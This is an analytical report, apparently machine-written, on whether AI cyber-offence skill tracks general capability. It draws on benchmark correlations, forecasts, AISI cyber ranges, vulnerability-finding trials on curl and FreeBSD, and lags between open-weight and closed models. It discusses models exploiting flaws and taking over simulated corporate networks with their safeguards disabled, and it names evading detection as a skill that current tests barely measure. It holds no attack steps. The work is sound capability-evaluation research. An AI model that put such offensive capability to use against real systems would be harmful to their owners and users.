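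These three factors could still partly reflect a single general factor. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. But reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and the sample was so small that the true correlation could be zero.

The best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). Kearns's objection about model size applies here too, since all three factors rise with size (correlations of 0.49 to 0.70). But size cannot easily explain why tuning goes with a gain on one factor and a loss on another. A simpler explanation is that tuned models have learned to answer people rather than continue ordinary text, so they do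 worse when tested on continuing it.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method, better suited to small samples, also gave factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Burnell and colleagues had labelled a test of spotting toxic comments as comprehension and a test of truthfulness as knowledge, but both loaded mainly on reasoning. A test's subject therefore does not reliably predict which factor it loads on, and tests labelled "cyber" could load on different factors. None of the 27 tasks was a coding or security task, so the analysis could not show which factors such tests would load on.

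General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's more recent *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people, from crowd workers to top performers, on the same kind of single scale that Epoch's index uses for models. With all the benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than experts. Researchers had mostly tested average people on puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for models but had tested experts on difficult science, and one scale could not fit both kinds of test.

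An extension of Epoch's index from September 2026 has four axes instead of one:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(loading₁ × ability₁ + … + loading₄ × ability₄ − difficulty)

The floor is the score from guessing. The four axes correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores far better than a single-axis model, by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic measure, with a standard error of 33. It also beat a three-axis model by 191 points. Scores on general benchmarks therefore have more than one dimension, at least when the table includes people.

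It is less certain what the dimensions are. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the statistical model must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. The model's builders therefore assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis. They also favored solutions in which each new release in a model family is better than the one before, which builds in some of the shared improvement that the deep and contingent worlds are supposed to explain. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, but four reached a second solution in which the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models sit differently on the agentic axis, the one closest to security work.

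None of the benchmarks the builders name as typical of the four axes is a security test, and none of the human scores comes from one. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab says the original scale could rank a set of cybersecurity tasks, but one set could not define its own axis. The four-axis model therefore cannot settle whether cyber skill is separate.

Its formula may also be a poor fit for security. It adds the abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. But an agent that cannot get into a network gains nothing from knowing what to do once inside. The builders tried a version in which a task requires all of its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

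### Skills unique to security

The second doubt comes from the range of work that attackers do. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* divides the skills unique to security into five groups: gathering information about a target, building security-specific software, using existing tools, avoiding detection, and gaining access. Gaining access includes deceiving people as well as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Irregular also distinguishes a skill from the setting where it is used. For example, gathering information from outside an organisation is very different from gathering it inside the organisation's network.

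The April 2025 version separates three skills that people often group together as "finding vulnerabilities": discovering vulnerabilities, developing exploits, and recognising which systems have an already known weakness and which of those systems matter most. A model with broad knowledge of published flaws could be good at the third even if it had little ability to analyse new code.

Irregular's taxonomy omits coding, planning and long agentic work, although Irregular thinks coding and cyber skill probably correlate highly in AI systems. It argues that if the list included general skills that help with security, there would be no clear place to stop, since command of English helps too. It does list building security tools, despite the overlap with ordinary programming, because in its experience the two are distinct enough to test separately.

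Irregular's taxonomy is a sensible list of tasks that shows where skills might separate, but Irregular reports no scores, so the list is not evidence that they do. Ilić and Gignac also began with a sensible list, of four kinds of test, and the scores did not group by kind.

Avoiding detection and deceiving people have the least in common with programming, so they are the skills most likely to vary independently of it. The main cyber benchmarks hardly measure them. For example, the simulated networks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. The high correlations between general and cyber scores therefore come from the part of security that most resembles ordinary technical work.

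### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Exploit development and vulnerability discovery may improve at different rates. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development with Mythos Preview, the skill that Epoch's Cyber-ECI mostly measures, but could not tell whether vulnerability discovery had improved as much.

Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding vulnerabilities,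 and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Exploit development and discovery are at least partly separate if the first jumped and the second did not, but the measurements are not comparable enough to establish this. Benchmarks measured exploit development on fixed sets of tasks, while the evidence on discovery is a count of published flaws, which depends on spending as well as skill. The two skills also help each other, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains the model's low rate of false alarms.

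### Recognising a flaw in a supplied excerpt

AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability scanning, offered more direct evidence that discovery does not depend on the most capable models. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, extracted the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results were mixed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, which only one model explained fully.

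Fort calls this a "jagged" frontier, meaning no model is best at everything in security. The table shows the six models that were run repeatedly on both the original and the repaired FreeBSD code. The harmless program is a short exercise that only looks unsafe.

| Model | Harmless program judged correctly | FreeBSD flaw recognised | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe | Grade on OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
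| GPT-OSS-120b | No | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Qwen3 32B | In 3 of 4 runs | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | No | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |

The results on the repaired code greatly weaken the headline finding. The six models recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that called everything unsafe would also have been right every time on the original code, and half the time across both versions. The models were right two thirds of the time across both.

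False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase than in an excerpt. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model flags all five but also flags 5% of the sound functions. It would raise about 500 false alarms, and only about 1% of its reports would be correct. If it flagged two thirds of the sound functions, the rate for repaired versions in the table, it would raise more than 6,600 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, because repaired code closely resembles the flawed original.

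A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, similarly objected that picking out a needle beside a single straw is much easier than finding it in a haystack. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. The prompts often contained hints, and the models had no tools. He replies that a well-designed system narrows the search first, so the value lies in the system rather than the model. AISLE sells such a system. His reply matters to the question of separate skills because he concedes that searching a large codebase is a different task from recognising a flaw, and AISLE tested only recognition.

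The changing ranks are also weaker evidence for several skills than they seem. The harmless program and the repaired code both test whether a model can tell that code is safe. If that were one stable skill, models that did well on one should also do well on the other. Yet the three models that were right about the harmless program every time failed on the repaired code every time, and GPT-OSS-120b did the reverse. Each column comes from a single piece of code, so chance and the quirks of that code could explain most of the changes in rank. To show that the skills are separate, AISLE would need to test many examples of each and find that models keep their rank within a skill but change rank between skills.

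### A search of a real codebase

A scan of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, gives a more realistic picture of vulnerability discovery. Curl has 176,000 lines of code, which people have searched for flaws for many years. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project. The model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug.

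Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than those tools, though he noted that this was a single codebase and that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl.

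Later events make it unlikely that curl was close to running out of flaws. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities found by a community effort, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In the autumn, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22, one of them of high severity. By November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. Some may have been in code written after May, but the 25-year-old flaw was certainly there for the first scan to find. The meagre result in May therefore partly reflects the limits of that scan, and does not show that a better searcher would have found nothing more.

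A comparison in August suggests that results depend heavily on how the search is run. Stenberg had reported that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more in curl. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports, and within days the curl team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than the excerpts, because the code was in current use and people outside AISLE judged the findings. But AISLE uses models from several developers, and Fort does not say which ones found the six flaws, so they may have been as capable as the models that found nothing. The result supports the claim that the system around the model matters, but it does not rank models by discovery skill.

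Anthropic's own scanning service also shows that a model can be good at finding faults but poor at judging their importance. In November it sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified a real problem. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but said they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Part of the gap arose because the curl team had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

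### Short tasks and long operations

AISI has better-controlled evidence that cyber scores can diverge. Its July 2026 report compared two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with models that only their developers can run. The models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered skills such as vulnerability research and cryptography. They also attempted AISI's 32-step corporate network, usually ten times each.

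DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading cyber models. GLM-5.2 showed a smaller gap, matching Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the network. The results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar, although AISI gives them less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

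A single cyber factor would not easily explain this pattern, because V4-Pro's strength on short tasks should then have carried over to the network. But the missing skill may not be a security skill. AISI cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan. Irregular's definition of cyber skill excludes planning, so a model that stalled for lack of planning would not count as weak at cyber. Testing the models on long programming tasks with no security content would help separate the two explanations. If V4-Pro also fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on those tasks, the gap would probably reflect the agentic dimension that Epoch AI's second component and the four-axis model both suggest.

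## Do general scores forecast the cyber scores of new models?

Correlations among existing models don't show whether general scores can predict how a new model will do on security tests. Forecasting is a harder test because the forecaster can't adjust the method after seeing the result. The forecaster first estimates how capable future models will be in general, then converts that estimate into a cyber score, and either step can go wrong. An error in the first step affects forecasts for coding and mathematics as well as security. Only an error in the second step that is specific to cyber tests is evidence that cyber skill is a separate capability.

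### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Two predict a benchmark score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability from date or compute, then use an S-curve to predict the score from that measure.

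The general measure is either the first principal component of a set of benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The site turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then repeated this, adding each predicted group to the data used for fitting. The best method used release date to predict the principal component, and the principal component to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error for leading models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when the Elo rating replaced the principal component, 12.5 when predicting directly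 from release date, and 11.9 when predicting directly from compute.

They also tested the second step alone, using each model's actual general capability. The typical error was 6.8 points with the principal component and 8.0 with the Elo rating, so general capability predicted these scores fairly well. But none of the six benchmarks tested security, and some of the forecasts covered only two months.

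To forecast future scores, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo rating, then used Elo rating to predict benchmark score. They chose Elo because most developers no longer publish training compute, while almost every leading model has a rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, giving each model the same simple set of tools and at most 50 messages. They also used METR's results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

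A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, such as giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple setups and the best public ones, except on RE-Bench, where they had no results from more elaborate setups.

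### What happened by the end of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed another set of forecasts, collected by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The 421 forecasters predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and many expected fast progress. The table shows their median forecasts beside Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues, simple setup | Pimpale and colleagues, best public setup | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
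|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The best public setups scored 16 points above the forecast on Cybench and 6 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's forecasts were also too low on Cybench, by 20 points, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, by 7. Cyber skill seems to have improved faster than coding skill in 2025.

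The difference disappears in the forecasts for simple setups. Those put SWE-bench Verified at 54% and Cybench at 55%, and the best results were 81% and 82%, 27 points higher in both cases. The difference therefore came only from the allowance for better elicitation, which was 33 points for coding and 11 for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues suspected at the time that the Cybench allowance was small because far less effort had gone into getting good results on it. If that effort came later, elicitation could account for the whole difference. We can't confirm this from the scores, because the best results of 2025 came from better models as well as better setups.

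Scores on RE-Bench were also well above the simple-setup forecast. Since results on three different kinds of test were all higher than forecast, the error is most likely in the first step, the estimate of general progress. One possible cause, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned about, is that they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning models became common. Reasoning models use more computing power on each answer.

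Two features of the tests also exaggerate the contrast between coding and security. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a 16-point miss amounts to about six tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had little room to exceed the 87% forecast, because all the models in Epoch AI's own runs had together solved only 87% of the problems.

The survey respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts had little to do with whether cyber is a separate skill. Some expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extrapolate from past scores. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high cyber scores for fear of scrutiny. Besides underestimating Cybench scores, the respondents underestimated scores on OSWorld, another agent test, by 13 points.

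The forecasts for 2025 thus give no good reason to think cyber skill diverged from general capability. The models of spring 2026 are a harder case. Pimpale and colleagues expected leading models to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Mythos Preview, which essentially saturated the test, came out that month.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the Cyber-ECI

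One benchmark with 40 tasks is a poor basis for judging a jump. Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, using the same item response method as its general index. Besides the exploit benchmarks, the set includes AISI's short tasks at four levels of difficulty, private cyber ranges run by AISI and OpenAI, and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's collection of 405 blockchain programs that real attackers had exploited. Lyptus Research, which studies the length of cyber tasks models can complete, ran two of the easier tests. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which a model writes rules for detecting attacks, is explicitly about defence.

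Leading models had followed a straight line on this index since early 2025. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so both models could be 3 to 5 months ahead.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. Someone who looked only at older tests would have missed this lead, because both models were near the top of those. The index also combines scores that were counted differently. Most count the result of one attempt, but SCONE-Bench counts a success in any of eight attempts, and OpenAI's ranges count a success in any of sixteen. Developers also ran several of the tests on their own models.

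Some people who saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, from partway through its development, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5. That version completed AISI's simulated corporate network half as often as the April version and never finished the industrial one. A model's cyber skill can therefore change a good deal late in its development. General scores for both versions would show whether its other skills changed as much.

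### Was the jump larger in cyber than in general?

A seven-month lead on cyber tests is evidence for a cyber factor only if the model's lead in general capability was smaller. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on its own version of the general index, which adds private benchmarks to the public ones. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the scores of earlier Claude models formed a clear line over time and that Mythos Preview scored above it. He thinks the model's larger size explains this.

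The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude but not for the field. On that scale, earlier Claude models had been well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, disputed that the conversion means much.

The comparison depends heavily on which models set the trend. Epoch AI measured the seven-month cyber lead against the leading models of all developers, so the matching general comparison is Naam's. If Naam is right, Mythos Preview was much further ahead in cyber than in general capability, as we would expect if there were a cyber factor. Mowshowitz thinks the conversion is meaningful but prefers to compare Claude with Claude, because Mythos Preview should share the weaknesses that held earlier Claude models back on general tests. That comparison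 also shows a jump in general capability, but it needs to be matched with a cyber trend for Claude models alone.

GPT-5.5 allows a cleaner comparison, because Epoch AI publishes general index scores for it and for most of the models before it. A straight line through the successive record-holders from o3-mini (January 2025) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), leaving out OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, rises by about 1.1 points a month. The line reaches 159.1 in late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Its general capability was on the trend or slightly below it, while its cyber skill was about three months ahead.

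A cyber factor would produce a difference in that direction, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 on the general index is 155.4 to 165.8, which is from about three months behind that line to six months ahead of it. Even a real difference could come from skill at long computer tasks, so it would be better to compare cyber progress with progress on long programming tasks.

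### How fast task lengths have grown

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* makes that comparison. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model has an 80% chance of success. METR does the same for software tasks, but with a 50% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's measure.

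In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over roughly the same period, also at 80% reliability.

Cyber's doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 over a year, and software's 4.2 months multiplies it by about 7.2. These growth rates are close, and the software figure falls inside the range for cyber. If anything, cyber skill was growing slightly more slowly than software skill before the new models arrived.

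The general view predicts similar rates, but they are weak evidence for it because the "contingent" world would produce them too. Whether a model that beats the trend on one kind of task also beats it on the other is more informative. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's cyber trend, but adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortened METR's doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

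This suggests a larger jump in cyber, but one model has a limited effect on a line fitted to many, so the small change in the software trend doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was on it. The size of the cyber jump is also uncertain, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five. When a model passes nearly every task, the data can't show where its reliability would start to fall.

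AISI made the tests harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit probably hides part of recent models' progress, because AISI found on its ranges that they gain more than older models from a larger token allowance.

### How far open-weight models trail

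Open-weight models provide another check, because their developers usually have less money and make different choices about training. If cyber skill follows general capability, these models should lag the leading closed models by about as much on cyber tests as on general ones, with lag measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same level.

| Measure | Date of analysis | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
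|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | 2025 | Models released January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 / 5 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
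| Cyber-ECI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber lags are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average general lag of 4 months in May 2026. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. These figures are hard to compare because the analyses are five months apart and only the first describes an average rather than a single model. If the difference of two or three months is real, it could mean that open-weight developers put less effort into security skills, or that those skills are harder to copy.

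GLM-5.2 has both general and cyber results from nearly the same time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that the model matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. AISI found that it matched models from 4 months earlier on short cyber tasks and from just under 7 months earlier on the ranges. So GLM-5.2 trailed by about the same amount on short cyber tasks as in general, and it fell further behind only on the ranges, where the tasks were longer. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though still well behind the strongest closed American models.

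Lags measured this way are also coarse. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 may match only Opus 4.5, which adds two and a half months to its lag. That step accounts for nearly all of the difference between GLM-5.2's two cyber results.

The general lag may be longer than four months, too. Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 1.1 points a month, 8 points is about seven months of progress, the same as the lag on the Cyber-ECI. The two methods give different results because closed models improve in uneven steps and a lag is measured back to one particular release.

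Private tests could also explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot practise on, and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. AISI's cyber tasks are private, as are several tests in the Cyber-ECI, while general indices rely more on public benchmarks. According to the essay, part of the gap on private benchmarks may be an artefact, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that can degrade their performance.

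A lag of six or seven months is not unusual outside security either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, including the GLM and DeepSeek families, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the general index since 2023.

The change over time is harder to reconcile with a single general factor. Between 2025 and mid-2026, the average general lag grew from 3 months to 4, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7. If both comparisons are sound, open-weight models narrowed the gap in cyber while falling slightly further behind in general capability, possibly because their developers began to train heavily for coding and agent work. Such training would improve results on security tests even without a focus on security. However,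 the groups of models differ from year to year, and a one-month change in the general lag is too small to mean much.

### From no passes to a pass every time

Some cyber results look too abrupt for any general score to have forecast them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier corporate network, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished, as did GPT-6.2 Astra.

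AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

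The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, one developer's series of models went from no successes to succeeding on every attempt, which at first sight is hard to reconcile with steady progress.

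Tests with more gradual scoring show a smaller change between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of finding unknown flaws in real systems, the rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite".

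As in the earlier example of a ten-step exploit, moderate gains at each step multiply over a whole task, and repeated tries make the change even more abrupt. Suppose an agent has time for 50 tries at each of a range's ten obstacles. If each try succeeds 2.5% of the time, the agent has a 72% chance of getting past any one obstacle and about a 4% chance of getting past all ten. If each try succeeds 9% of the time, those chances rise to 99% and 91%. The odds of success on a single try have risen about fourfold, roughly as much as on CyScenarioBench. Yet the weaker agent would probably fail ten runs in a row, while the stronger one would have a fair chance of succeeding in eleven in a row.

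The writer Scott Alexander made the same point about Mythos Preview in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. If an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year, its score on a test of tasks that require an IQ of 120 will stay at zero for twenty years and then jump to 100%. Alexander noted that Cybench scores, by contrast, had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Mowshowitz agreed that almost any steady rise can be made to look sudden, but replied that sometimes the tasks above the threshold are the ones that matter. For a company with a network like Zero Energy, the change between two models was sudden in practice, however smooth the underlying progress was.

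Forecasters could therefore be right about general capability, and right that cyber skill follows it, but still be unable to predict when a model will pass a test like Zero Energy. They need the test's difficulty to place it on the S-curve, and when every score so far is zero, they have only a lower limit for that difficulty. With a slope of 0.20, a model 20 index points below a test's difficulty has a 1.8% chance of success, and a model 40 points below has a 0.03% chance. Either model would probably fail all ten of ten attempts. But if the index rises 1.1 points a month, models would reach an even chance of success in about a year and a half in the first case and about three years in the second.

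Giving credit for each completed step reduces this uncertainty. AISI's older corporate network is scored this way, and scores on it rose over many models before Mythos Preview completed it. Zero Energy has no planted sequence of steps to count, which makes it more like a real network but gives forecasters less data.

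## How much of the correlation comes from release dates and flawed tests?

Newer models beat older ones on almost every test, because developers train them with more computing power, more data and better methods. Within one generation, larger models usually beat smaller ones. Two skills can therefore correlate across models even if they are otherwise unrelated, just as children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabulary both grow with age.

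Suppose three models from 2024 score 20, 25 and 30 on a coding test and 12, 8 and 12 on a security test. Three models from 2026 score 70, 75 and 80 on coding and 62, 58 and 62 on security. The correlation between coding and security scores is zero within each year but 0.98 across all six models.

### Holding the release date fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would correlate among models released at the same time. If r stands for an ordinary correlation, the formula is:

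partial correlation = [r(cyber, general) − r(cyber, date) × r(general, date)] / √[(1 − r(cyber, date)²) × (1 − r(general, date)²)]

Suppose cyber and general scores correlate at 0.90, and each correlates with release date at 0.90. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 between them. Subtracting that from 0.90 leaves 0.09, and dividing by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 gives a partial correlation of 0.47. If the two scores correlate at 0.85 instead, the difference is 0.04 and the partial correlation is 0.21. Among models released on the same date, general scores would account for 22% of the variation in cyber scores in the first case and 4% in the second.

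A difference of 0.05 between two high correlations thus more than halves the estimate. The estimate is also very uncertain in small samples. With 20 models, the 95% interval around 0.47 runs from about 0.02 to 0.76. The correlations of 0.86 for security knowledge and 0.89 for capture-the-flag tasks came from samples of about this size, so they are weak evidence about models of the same age.

Defenders of the general view have a good objection to controlling for release date. Models improve because developers make them better at reasoning, among other things. If better reasoning raises both cyber and general scores, release date is a proxy for that shared cause, and controlling for date removes real shared progress along with the coincidental part of the correlation.

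The right correlation to use depends on the question. A forecaster can use the ordinary correlation, because next year's models will probably differ from this year's in much the same ways as this year's differ from last year's. Someone who wants to know whether one developer's models can be unusually good at security for their general level needs to compare models released around the same time. Those models may still differ in size, since developers often release large and small versions of a model close together.

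### What remains after removing model size

Kearns tested how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on each task. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains after this adjustment.

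In Kearns's alternative to factor models that ignore size, each capability depends partly on size:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + a part specific to the model

Kearns's model then uses an S-curve to convert capabilities into scores, and allows for errors specific to each task. In an ordinary factor model without the S-curve, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

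Kearns takes this as a sign that size created the illusion of a dominant factor. But a version with the S-curve and without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate with one another, so a general factor could still lie behind them.

Kearns then compared how well different methods predict scores on unfamiliar tasks. Each method estimated the models' capabilities from 18 tasks, was fitted to the weaker 80% of models' scores on the remaining task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's method, 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.56 for model size alone.

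Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. Both methods use test scores, and both had less than half the error of predictions from parameter count alone, which suggests that the general dimension reflects more than size. None of the 19 tasks involves security, and Kearns did not control for release date.

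### Which models a study includes

The spread of models in a sample can raise or lower a correlation. A wide spread raises it, which favours the view that cyber skill follows general capability. Epoch AI's example is METR's time horizon, which has results for models released between 2019 (GPT-2 XL) and 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5).

Testing models with a narrow range of general scores lowers the correlation. If two scores correlate at 0.90 across many models, and a study includes only models whose general scores are a third as spread out, the correlation drops to about 0.57. The relationship between the skills is the same, but noise makes up a larger share of the differences between models.

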